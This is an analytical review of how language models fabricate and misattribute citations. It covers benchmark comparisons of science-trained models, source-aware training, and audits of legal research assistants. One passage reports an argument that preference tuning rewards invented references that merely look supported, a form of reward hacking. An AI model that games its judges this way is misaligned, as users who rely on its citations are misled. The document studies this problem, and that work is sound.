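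The program ignores authors, year and journal, since these often differ even when the cited work is real, for example when a preprint came out a year before the journal version. A citation with a real title and invented authors therefore passes, although it would be a fabrication under some of the definitions in the first section. The program also rejects real works that CrossRef doesn't index.

In an earlier version of the paper, the measure was called CiteHal and accepted titles that were 80% alike. Abu Ahmad and colleagues then checked 115 references by hand and found this rule too lenient, because it had accepted 24 invented references and rejected one real one. A 90% rule accepted 8 invented references and rejected 3 real ones. A 95% rule was no more accurate overall, because it rejected more real works.

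Near-misses are common because invented titles often resemble real ones. For example, the made-up titles "Soil Bacteria in Cold Climates" and "Soil Bacteria in Wet Climates" are 88% alike by one common formula, which divides twice the number of shared characters by the total number of characters in both titles. If only the first existed, the second would pass the 80% rule but fail the 90% rule.

Even at 90%, 8 of the 39 references that passed were invented. By these counts, only 34 of the 115 were real (the paper reports 35). CiteVal also gives full credit for citing a real paper on an unrelated subject, so true attribution accuracy is probably lower than these scores.

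### Lower citation scores in every pair

In the table, the number before each arrow is for the general model and the number after it is for the science-trained one. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The last two columns come from the earlier version of the paper, which used an 80% rule.

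| General model → science-trained model | Median CiteVal | Effect size | Mean score, 80% rule | References per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.364 → 0.250 | 0.24 | 0.580 → 0.476 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.167 → 0 | 0.14 | 0.431 → 0.373 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.200 → 0.200 | 0.15 | 0.466 → 0.437 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.200 → 0.118 | 0.47 | 0.507 → 0.294 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
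| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.333 → 0.167 | 0.51 | 0.524 → 0.341 | 7.7 → 5.7 |
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0 → 0 | 0.39 | 0.114 → 0.019 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.333 → 0 | 0.49 | 0.464 → 0.264 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

Two medians are equal, but in a prompt-by-prompt comparison the science-trained model scored significantly lower in all seven pairs. The stricter title rule lowered the scores but didn't change the direction of the difference. At 90%, the mean fell from 0.274 for Qwen3-8B to 0.164 for S1-Base-8B, and from 0.400 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.327 for OpenScholar-8B. Larger models generally cited better, yet S1-Base-32B had a lower median than Qwen3-8B, a general model a quarter of its size.

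The scores alone aren't enough to conclude that scientific training makes models invent references more often, because the science-trained models also listed fewer references, and CiteVal penalizes short lists. If every list had the average length for its model, Llama-3.1-8B's mean of 0.400 and OpenScholar's 0.327 would both correspond to about 31% of references being real. On this rough calculation, OpenScholar scored lower than its parent because it gave fewer references. The same calculation gives 19% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for S1-Base-8B, so in that pair the quality of the references does seem to have declined.

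SciLitLLM1.5-7B gave no usable references for 230 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with one prompt for Qwen2.5-7B. S1-Base-32B gave none for 304. If such prompts scored zero, they account for roughly two-thirds of the drop in SciLitLLM's mean under the 80% rule and about a quarter of the drop in S1-Base-32B's. In some of these cases the model may have sensibly abstained, and in others the program may have been unable to extract a reference from the text.

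SciTulu-7B often copied the two sample references from the prompt. Abu Ahmad and colleagues discarded those copies, so its average is only 0.2 references. Copying the samples is a serious failure for an assistant that has to cite, but it is different from inventing a paper.

### Weaker evidence about the text

The paragraphs themselves changed less consistently. Support for their claims, as measured by OpenFActScore, fell in all four SciLitLLM and S1-Base pairs, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.30. For example, the median score fell from 0.706 for Qwen3-8B to 0.630 for S1-Base-8B. OpenScholar's score fell very slightly (effect size 0.09), and neither SciTulu model differed significantly from the general model it came from.

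Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran VeriScore on only three pairs. The median score fell from 0.611 to 0.556 for SciLitLLM1.5-7B, stayed at 0.688 for SciTulu-70B, and rose from 0.619 to 0.651 for OpenScholar. They attribute the rise to OpenScholar's retrieval system, but they also describe the benchmark as closed-book, so it isn't clear that the system retrieved anything.

Both programs have trouble with scientific claims. OpenFActScore can mark a true claim as unsupported if the survey paper doesn't mention it. VeriScore uses whatever Google returns as evidence, and its most common source for arts and humanities was Facebook.

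In a pilot study by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, ten annotators, two for each field, judged 958 claims. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa with the annotators was 0.05 for OpenFActScore and 0.27 for VeriScore. VeriScore's figure may be inflated because the annotators mainly consulted the same Google results it used. Kappa between the two annotators in each field was only 0.30 on whether a claim was factual.

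The citation result is more reliable than the one about factual claims because it is fairly clear whether a title exists, and the CrossRef check was right for 90% of the references in the manual audit.

General models also did better than medical ones in two studies of image interpretation, though neither study tested citations. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-Med and Qwen3-VL with MedGemma, each pair equal in size. The general models did better on every kind of image, but MedGemma descends from Google's Gemma, not Qwen3-VL, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) gives median hallucination-free rates of 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in ordinary accuracy, so checking accuracy alone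 would have missed this gap.

### Assertive wording and internal confidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues describe science-trained models as "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive", but the results for the individual pairs of models give this limited support. If it were generally true, readers would have reason to distrust a domain assistant's tone.

A program rated the wording of each sentence by how certain it sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6. Internal confidence is the average log probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, so a value closer to zero means higher confidence. S1-Base-8B's median of −0.141 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 87%, and Qwen3-8B's −0.095 to about 91%.

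| Science-trained model | Certainty of wording (median) | Log probability per token (median) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 4.821 → 4.820 | −0.358 → −0.370 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 4.845 → 4.806 | −0.114 → −0.168 |
| SciTulu-7B | 4.812 → 4.854 | −0.162 → −0.226 |
| S1-Base-8B | 4.892 → 4.940 | −0.095 → −0.141 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 4.860 → 4.845 | −0.112 → −0.097 |
| S1-Base-32B | 4.877 → 4.898 | −0.147 → −0.107 |
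| SciTulu-70B | 4.826 → 4.839 | −0.202 → −0.166 |

Both halves of the claim clearly hold for only two models, SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B. OpenScholar would be a third, but the 0.006 rise in its mean wording score is not statistically significant. The SciLitLLM models became slightly less assertive. The three largest science-trained models became more confident internally, which is the opposite of the claim.

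The claim comes from comparing a pool of nine general models with the seven science-trained ones. The general group includes two Llama 2 chat models that don't belong to any of the pairs. These two are among the most internally confident models in the study and among the least assertive, so including them pushes the pooled result toward the claim on both measures.

The wording also changed very little. No median moved by more than 0.05 on the scale, which a reader would be unlikely to notice. Log probability changed more in several pairs, but it reflects more than doubt about facts. If "Researchers" and "Scientists" are equally good ways to begin a sentence, each word gets a lower probability, although the model may still state the fact correctly. Of the seven general models in the pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had by far the lowest internal confidence and also the best citation score.

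### Forgetting, style and data quality

Abu Ahmad and colleagues offer several explanations for the results. One is the loss of old facts described in the previous section, usually called catastrophic forgetting. Unlike learning to guess from unfamiliar examples, forgetting can affect only references the model could once recall.

Kaplan and colleagues have a mathematical account of how such damage could happen. They treat the model's memory as pairs of vectors, with a key $k$ for each subject and a direction $u$ for each answer. When training teaches the model that a new subject $x'$ has answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $x$ changes by

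$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{x'},\, k_x\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are inner products. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that the invented Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. After enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy.

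Paper titles and author names within one field resemble each other closely, so references could be especially prone to this kind of interference, though Kaplan's team tested places and other short facts rather than references. Dang and colleagues found a related effect, in which learning new facts weakens a model's attention to the names in a question and makes it rely more on the surrounding words. Such a model might produce a reference typical of the field instead of the right one.

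A model can forget facts even without training on a huge scientific corpus. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, and its accuracy on facts outside the training set fell 7.4 points from its peak. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, accuracy fell 0.9 points. However, in their main experiment, this restriction also prevented the model from learning new facts. They caution that some "forgotten" facts may still be in the weights but be harder to recall.

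Other evidence suggests that the damage is usually modest. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses, because a model may forget one fact and learn another. They also subtracted the forgetting expected by chance, since a model that guesses at random between two options both before and after training will appear to forget 25% of the answers. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less.

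Harmon and colleagues also noticed that the specialized models followed instructions less well. For example, a coding model asked who the US president was might answer and then continue into computer code. Weaker instruction-following would explain much of SciFactCheck's citation results, including SciTulu-7B's copying, the short lists and perhaps the missing ones. In that case, the model might still have learned about real papers but fail to list them when asked.

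The second explanation is that models pick up the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. This fits S1-Base-8B, but it can't be the general cause, because SciLitLLM's wording became less assertive while its factual and citation scores fell. All seven models also listed fewer references than the general models they came from, so they didn't learn to cite heavily either.

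The third explanation is that scientific corpora contain errors and outdated claims. Abu Ahmad and colleagues support it by citing *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025), but that study's results suggest a different problem. Newman's team fine-tuned three models either on accurate text from Wikipedia or on the models' own writing, which they filtered with a small classifier that uses a model's internal values to predict whether a claim is true. On medical terms, the share of correct claims from Llama-2-7B-Chat was 33.2% before fine-tuning, 48.9% after training on the Wikipedia text and 65.1% after training on its own filtered writing. On plot summaries, training on the accurate text reduced the share from 47.4% to 25.8%. Removing errors from a scientific corpus may therefore not be enough if the material is unfamiliar to the model, as Gekhman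 and colleagues' results would also suggest.

SciFactCheck can't separate these causes. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in training method, choice of texts and proportions of data, so each pair shows the combined effect of all of one developer's training choices. They also did not test whether a particular fact or reference present in the parent model was missing from the science-trained model.

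Support for factual claims fell most in the four models with continued pretraining on scientific text and hardly at all in the three without it, as one would expect if absorbing many new facts damages old ones. Citation scores, however, fell sharply for SciTulu, which did not have continued pretraining, and only slightly for SciLitLLM, which did. Forgetting may explain much of the factual decline, while changes in how the models respond to requests for references may explain more of the citation decline. This is a guess, since it rests on only four model families. A proper test would train copies of one model on equal amounts of scientific and general text, then ask each for references that the original could name.

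SciFactCheck also provides little evidence about how a domain assistant performs outside its field, because all its prompts concern academic subjects. Its philosophy topics are the closest to an out-of-field test for SciTulu, whose known training data leans toward biomedicine, chemistry, materials and AI. In the earlier version of the study, citation scores were higher in arts and humanities than in the other fields, possibly because famous philosophical works are easy to remember. Harmon and colleagues tested specialized models on general knowledge and found losses in most subjects, particularly in the models specialized for mathematics, but they used multiple-choice questions and did not ask for sources.

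## Training a model to name its sources from memory

S1-Base was trained on 170 million scientific papers but still cited sources worse than the general model it came from. Training on a document doesn't by itself teach a model to name that document as the source of a fact. A few research teams have tried to teach this directly by putting an identifier for each document into the training text. The most developed attempt raised citation precision on one test from 2% to 33%, but most citations were still wrong.

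### Why citations from memory go wrong

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, write the probability of an answer together with its source as

$$P(r \mid z)\; P(c \mid r, z)$$

where $z$ is the question, $r$ the answer and $c$ the identifier of a document that supports it. Ordinary pretraining gives a model plenty of practice at the first factor and very little at the second. A web page's title appears once, if at all, and the facts further down carry no label. When a user asks for a source, the model produces text that resembles a reference.

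Models can cite famous works from memory more reliably, because thousands of other papers repeat the same reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports Niimi's finding that references become more accurate as the cited paper's citation count rises. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten commercial models and checked them against three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% had no match, and every model did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. A company's own manuals are even harder to cite from memory, because hardly anyone outside the company cites them.

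Newer models still fabricate references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, five models released in 2026 gave a fabricated reference in 35.3% of their responses and a fully correct one in 31.8%. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found the most errors in author lists and DOIs, and a sharp drop in accuracy after the first two references in a list.

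Later stages of training may add to the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers that judges prefer, rewards answers that look supported. A judge who doesn't look up a reference will rate an invented one as highly as a real one.

Fine-tuning on answers that contain citations can also teach a model to produce citations without making them accurate. *GRACE* (2026) tested CLeAR-4B, a small model fine-tuned on questions about Canadian statutes with the text of the law in its input. With the statute supplied, 19.5% of its citations had no support in the source text. Without the statute, this rose to 83.2%. CLeAR-4B still quoted more passages per answer than the general model Qwen3-4B (1.4 compared with 0.9). A lawyer would probably find those answers more convincing than Qwen3-4B's, but would have little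 reason to.

### Galactica and source-aware training

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) at Meta made an early attempt to build citation into training. In *Galactica*, they trained models on 48 million papers and other scientific material. They rewrote each citation as a title and a surname, such as "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter", between two special markers. A user could then type a sentence and an opening marker, and the model would predict which paper to cite.

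The largest version, with 120 billion weights, named the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts. It also recovered the original citation at 36.6% of 1,869 places in real papers. A keyword search scored 30.9% and 5.3% on the same tests. Taylor and colleagues suggested that language models could become a better way to explore the literature than search engines.

*Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024) later reported the opposite result. BM25, a standard keyword search, placed 19.4% of the right computer science papers in its top ten, while the 6.7-billion-weight Galactica placed only 4.1%. The test used different papers and left out the two largest versions of Galactica, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that Galactica's advantage depended on its size or on the choice of test.

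Galactica also solved a slightly different problem from a domain assistant's. It learned which paper a scientist would cite at a given point, which may not be the document from which the model learned the fact. Khalifa and colleagues wanted the model to name the training document itself. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four fictitious people, and gave each an identifier made from the surnames, such as `bro-goo-aus-joh`. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, on these documents. Then they used half of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions with an identifier, and tested it on the other half.

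When the identifier appeared once, at the end of each document, the model answered most questions correctly but could hardly cite at all. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the model having tied the identifier to the whole document, while a question concerns a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence greatly improved its citations, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.

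The repetition lengthened the training text by about 80%. Training also required several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. Putting the same fact into more documents improved the answers but not the citations.

### How Cite Pretrain ties facts to titles

The fictitious biographies are short sentences built from templates, and real documents are much less regular. For *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled a corpus of about 392 million tokens from Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a collection of fictional documents written after the base models' training. The fictional documents are the most relevant to a company with unpublished manuals, because in both cases the model has to learn the facts and their sources from scratch.

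Huang and colleagues used each document's title as its identifier, and had a language model rename documents until no two titles were the same. In a preliminary test, they trained a small Llama model on scientific papers with different kinds of identifiers, then gave it the text of a paper and had it rank the identifiers. The model ranked the correct identifier first for 53.3% of papers when the identifiers were titles, compared with 2.0% when they were number codes that grouped similar papers together.

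Suppose the manufacturer of the invented pump from the first section publishes a note called *Corvane P4 Seal Life at Sea*, which states that the shaft seal lasts about nine months in salt water because the steel spring behind it corrodes. The table shows the training text that each step would produce from this note.

| Step | Training text | What the model practices |
|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | The full note, followed by its title | Predicting the title from the whole text |
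| Active indexing, forward | A question, "What happens to the steel spring in *Corvane P4 Seal Life at Sea*?", and the answer, "Salt water corrodes it, so the seal lasts only about nine months." | Predicting facts from the title |
| Active indexing, backward | A task, "Explain why pumps on ships need new seals so often and how to prevent it", and the answer, "Salt water corrodes the steel spring (*Corvane P4 Seal Life at Sea*). Bronze springs resist it (*Spring Alloys for Marine Pumps*)." | Predicting titles from facts |

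Passive indexing is close to Khalifa and colleagues' method of putting the identifier at the end of each document, and has the same weakness. A technician who asks about seals doesn't paste in the source note, so the model has to recall the note's title from the question and its own answer.

Active indexing adds synthetic text for this purpose. In the forward direction, a language model picks up to ten entities, such as people, places or concepts, from each document and writes questions that mention both the entity and the document's title. In the backward direction, a program selects a passage and searches for related passages from one to three other documents. A language model then writes a task that requires facts from several of these passages, and an answer with a document title after each claim. The task must not mention the documents, since a real user wouldn't know which ones are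 relevant. Huang and colleagues discarded the roughly 5% of these answers that contained malformed titles.

The forward text came to 1.28 billion tokens and the backward text to 1.47 billion, together about seven times the original corpus. After training on all of it, the model was briefly fine-tuned on questions with cited answers. If this worked, the technician could ask how long a P4 seal lasts at sea and get "about nine months" with the title of the note, without any search.

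### What the training achieved

Huang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions. For ASQA (Wikipedia) and ELI5 (web pages), which require long answers, a second model judged whether the cited documents support each claim, much as in Gao and colleagues' measure. For SciQAG (scientific papers) and RepliQA, which require short answers, a citation counted only if it named the one document the question came from. In the table, the number before each arrow is for passive indexing and the number after it is for active indexing in both directions.

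| Questions | Qwen-2.5-3B precision | Qwen-2.5-3B recall | Qwen-2.5-7B precision | Qwen-2.5-7B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 17.1 → 23.9 | 17.4 → 24.2 | 24.1 → 30.9 | 24.2 → 31.1 |
| ELI5 | 7.1 → 19.7 | 7.2 → 19.8 | 8.9 → 29.3 | 9.0 → 29.5 |
| SciQAG | 1.1 → 20.0 | 1.6 → 23.0 | 2.4 → 32.6 | 2.4 → 33.6 |
| RepliQA | 1.8 → 10.5 | 2.4 → 15.8 | 2.4 → 24.4 | 2.5 → 25.7 |

The largest gain in precision was 30.2 points, for the 7B model on SciQAG, where recall rose by 31.2 points. Even there, about two in three citations named the wrong paper. The rule for short answers is a little harsh, because another document may contain the same fact. Huang and colleagues checked one set of RepliQA answers and found that 7% cited a different document that supported the answer. Allowing for this would not change the results much. The highest precision in these tests was 40.9%, for Qwen-2.5-14B on ASQA.

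Most of the improvement came from the backward text. On RepliQA, the 7B model reached a precision of 21.6% with backward text alone and 12.6% with forward text alone. The training affected citations far more than answers. On SciQAG, the 7B model's score for correct answers rose only from 65.7 to 66.6.

The ASQA scores need some caution because a model can cite the right Wikipedia article without recalling anything from it. The article's title is usually just the name of the thing the question is about, so the 7B model had a precision of 20.0% even without any training on the corpus. In another experiment, a small Llama model named the right Wikipedia article for 59.6% of trivia questions but answered 34.7% of them correctly.

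To measure how much models guessed in this way, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the RepliQA documents alone and ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average, so picking the most similar title would seldom work. The model's citation precision was 55.9% when the correct title was an obvious match and 40.0% when it was among the least obvious. Guessing from titles clearly helped, but the model had also learned which facts belonged to which document.

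### More text, more practice

In the RepliQA experiments, citation precision was still rising when the synthetic text reached 16 times the size of the original documents. Repeating the original documents with their titles instead raised the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2% and 54.2% on the same two tests. Training on paraphrases of the facts did better than repetition but worse than active indexing, which suggests that the model needs both varied wording and practice at using the titles.

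The models trained only on RepliQA cited its documents about twice as accurately as the model in the table, which was trained on the whole corpus. This is encouraging for a company with a few thousand manuals, since a small collection allows much more synthetic text per document. The quality of that text also matters. When Huang and colleagues generated the backward text with a 3-billion-weight model instead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an 8-billion-weight Llama's precision on RepliQA fell from 30.6% to 25.3%.

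Synthetic text can also contain hallucinations. One of the sample answers printed in the paper, credited to the Wikipedia article on the director Jack Arnold, places the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s, but it ran from 1971 to 1973. A model trained on such text would learn a false statement together with a citation for it.

### The comparison with GPT-4.1

Huang and colleagues also gave the questions to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, with three examples of cited answers. It answered far better than the trained 7B model, scoring 52.7 against 27.6 on ASQA and 93.0 against 66.6 on SciQAG. But its citation precision was 23.0% on ASQA, below the 7B model's 30.9%, and zero on ELI5 and SciQAG.

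GPT-4.1's zeros are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because language models had written or rewritten many of the web page titles in this corpus, and GPT-4.1 could hardly have known them. Huang and colleagues also restricted their own models' output to titles in the corpus, which they could not do for GPT-4.1. The comparison shows that a model can answer scientific questions very well and still be unable to name the papers the answers came from. It did not include newer commercial models, and it doesn't establish that a small trained model is better at citing in general.

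### A real title can still be the wrong one

Software can restrict the output while the model writes a citation by blocking every token that would not continue a title on the list. After "Corvane P4", it might allow only "Seal", "Service" and "Installation". The model therefore cannot cite a work that doesn't exist, however badly it has been trained. Khalifa and colleagues used the same technique with their identifiers.

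The restriction adds no knowledge to the model, however. Suppose that without it, the model would have cited an invented *Corvane P4 Marine Handbook*. With "Marine" blocked, it generates the most probable permitted token, which might lead to *Corvane P4 Installation Guide*, a real document that doesn't cover seals. The result is a misattribution instead of a fabricated citation. Every title in Huang and colleagues' results was real, so nearly all of the failed citations were misattributions.

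Some of these errors look convincing. When asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide, the model cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*. The title fits the question, but the document does not support the answer, which came from a different document about Boston. Huang and colleagues call this a "title lure". Other errors are easy to spot. The model accurately explained why online communities fall apart as they grow, but cited an article about the far right in Canada three times.

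A check that a cited work exists, such as the CrossRef search in SciFactCheck, would now pass every citation, including wrong ones. But the organization holds every document on the list, so a person or a program can compare the cited document with the answer. Instead of learning titles in training, an assistant could search for a supporting document after writing its answer, as some of the systems in the next section do.

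### Memory compared with search

Internal citation is attractive mainly because it works without a search system. Huang and colleagues estimate that a retrieval set-up like Gao and colleagues' needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question. Their own method adds no computation when the model answers, but its longest training run for the 7B model took 80 hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, not counting the generation of the synthetic text.

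Huang and colleagues also built two systems that combine memory and search. In the joint system, a model trained by active indexing receives five retrieved documents, assesses whether they are sufficient, and answers from them or from memory. The fallback system first tries to answer from the documents alone and uses the joint system if it finds them insufficient. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on RepliQA. In the poor-search column, about four in five documents came from a keyword search that did badly on these questions. In the good-search column, all of them came from a better, vector-based search.

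| System | Poor search | Good search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Search only | 19.8 | 62.2 |
| Joint | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Fallback | 32.9 | 62.5 |
| Better of memory and search for each question | 41.8 | 70.5 |

These figures are for answers, but Huang and colleagues also scored citations and again found that memory helps when search is poor but that good search outperforms memory. With good search, memory added only 0.3 points to the fallback system's score. The last row shows that it could have added much more, but the system rarely detected when the documents had led it to a wrong answer. Where memory alone was right and search alone was wrong, the fallback system gave the right answer only 6% of the time.

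*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives stronger evidence for training, though it measured only the accuracy of answers, not of citations. Training Llama 3 8B on synthetic text about a small document collection raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. Facts may be easier to store in the weights than the connections between facts and titles.

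The most serious drawback for a domain assistant is the difficulty of updating it. With internal citation, a company that revises the seal note has to generate new synthetic text and train the model again, whereas with retrieval it replaces one file. Even after retraining, the old figure may persist in the weights. Removing the withdrawn note from the list of permitted titles would stop the model from citing it, but the model could still give the old figure under another title.

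Each round of training can also damage what the model already knew, as the experiments on new facts suggest. Huang and colleagues measured this by training a model on RepliQA alone and then fine-tuning it to answer trivia questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 50.5%, compared with 56.0% for a model that had skipped the RepliQA training. Training on the same documents without titles gave 50.8%, so the titles did not cause the drop.

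Search therefore seems better for most organizations that can run it. Internal citation makes more sense for a fixed collection on an offline device, or as a backup for a search system that often fails.

A device of that kind would probably need a quantized model, but Huang and colleagues did not test one, and no follow-up appears to have done so. The only "8-bit" component in their paper is the optimizer, which stores some working values during training and is not part of the finished model. If output is restricted to known titles, quantization could not cause fabricated citations, but it could weaken the links between facts and titles and so cause more misattributions. Researchers have tested more directly whether models lose stored names at low precision, using software packages and simple facts.

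## Assistants that cite documents they have retrieved

The main risk with assistants that cite documents they have retrieved is misattribution rather than fabrication. The problem is clear in legal research, where publishers began selling such assistants in late 2023 and a lawyer who files a wrong citation may have to explain it to a judge.

On April 3, 2026, a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, an assistant from the legal publisher Westlaw. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) reports that the author apparently used the tool after August 2025, so the version was fairly recent. One brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) measured error rates for three legal assistants, but tested them between March and May 2024. LLRX cautions that the study appears to have tested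 older versions. Westlaw's tool apparently ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### An audit of three legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't later choose questions to suit a result. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy had answers that depended on a place or a date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

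They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, from the publisher LexisNexis, and to two tools from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers.

The graders judged correctness and groundedness separately. Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and the tool correctly answers yes. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. An answer counts as a hallucination if any part of it is false or if it is correct but misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. This standard is stricter than faithfulness, because an answer that accurately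 repeats an overruled case fails it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | 175 |

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more reliable.

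Westlaw's answers were the longest, and an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false statement. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's (350 words), its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. On this rough calculation, length could account for about half of the gap between the two products' rates.

The graders checked groundedness only when an answer was correct, so the rates combine false statements with misattributions and don't measure attribution accuracy. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and don't offer the rates as an estimate for everyday use. The grading seems sound, since a fourth grader who had only the written criteria re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85% of them.

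In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, the collateral counts as a return of part of the loan money, and it cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States*. The case is real and addresses this question, but the Court decided the opposite. It held that the property to be returned is the money the bank lost, not the collateral. A lawyer who confirmed that the case existed, or skimmed it to see whether it was about collateral, would not have noticed the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because finding them requires reading the source carefully.

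LexisNexis disputed the audit. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive, a news site for corporate lawyers, that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. He also defended the company's claim of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", explaining that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. The *Robers* citation would meet that standard. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, after every question would also meet it. Thomson Reuters had made a bolder claim before the audit, when one of its executives told an interviewer that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

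### Where the wrong citation comes from

All three tools list the documents their search returned. Magesh and colleagues compared these lists with the answers to work out what had probably gone wrong, and often found more than one cause.

In many cases the search missed the right source. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool.

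A search can also find text on the right subject that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a case that was still valid but described the old standard. Sources that didn't apply, because they were outdated or came from the wrong court or statute, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. A maintenance assistant that cited an outdated manual would make the same mistake.

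Some hallucinations occurred because the model misread what it found, and better search would not have helped much with these. Westlaw's tool cited a decision as recognizing players' property rights in the online world Second Life, but the passage described an announcement by the company that runs Second Life. Reasoning errors of this kind contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI.

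The model may also answer from memory and still cite a retrieved document. This is hard to establish for a commercial product, because the auditors could see which documents the search returned but not which excerpts reached the model. Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*, could check for it because they chose the model's input. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat how natural selection interacts with genetic drift, supplied only irrelevant sources, and instructed it to admit if no source addressed the question. The model wrote a textbook-style explanation with references after some of the sentences. Much of the explanation was true, which would make the references look more reliable than they were.

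A model can use the right passage but give it the wrong label. When asked for the top-ranked female tennis player, the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr-7b-β took the name from the right source but credited it to "Williams, 2022" instead of the source's actual label, "Online2602022, 2019". A restriction like the one on titles in *Cite Pretrain* would have blocked "Williams, 2022" only if no other supplied source had that label.

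### Citing while writing or afterward

An assistant can write each citation along with the sentence it supports, as Gao and colleagues' models do, or finish the answer first and then add citations. Adding them afterward lets the assistant compare finished sentences with the sources, but it can also make a made-up sentence look supported if the search finds a passage with similar wording.

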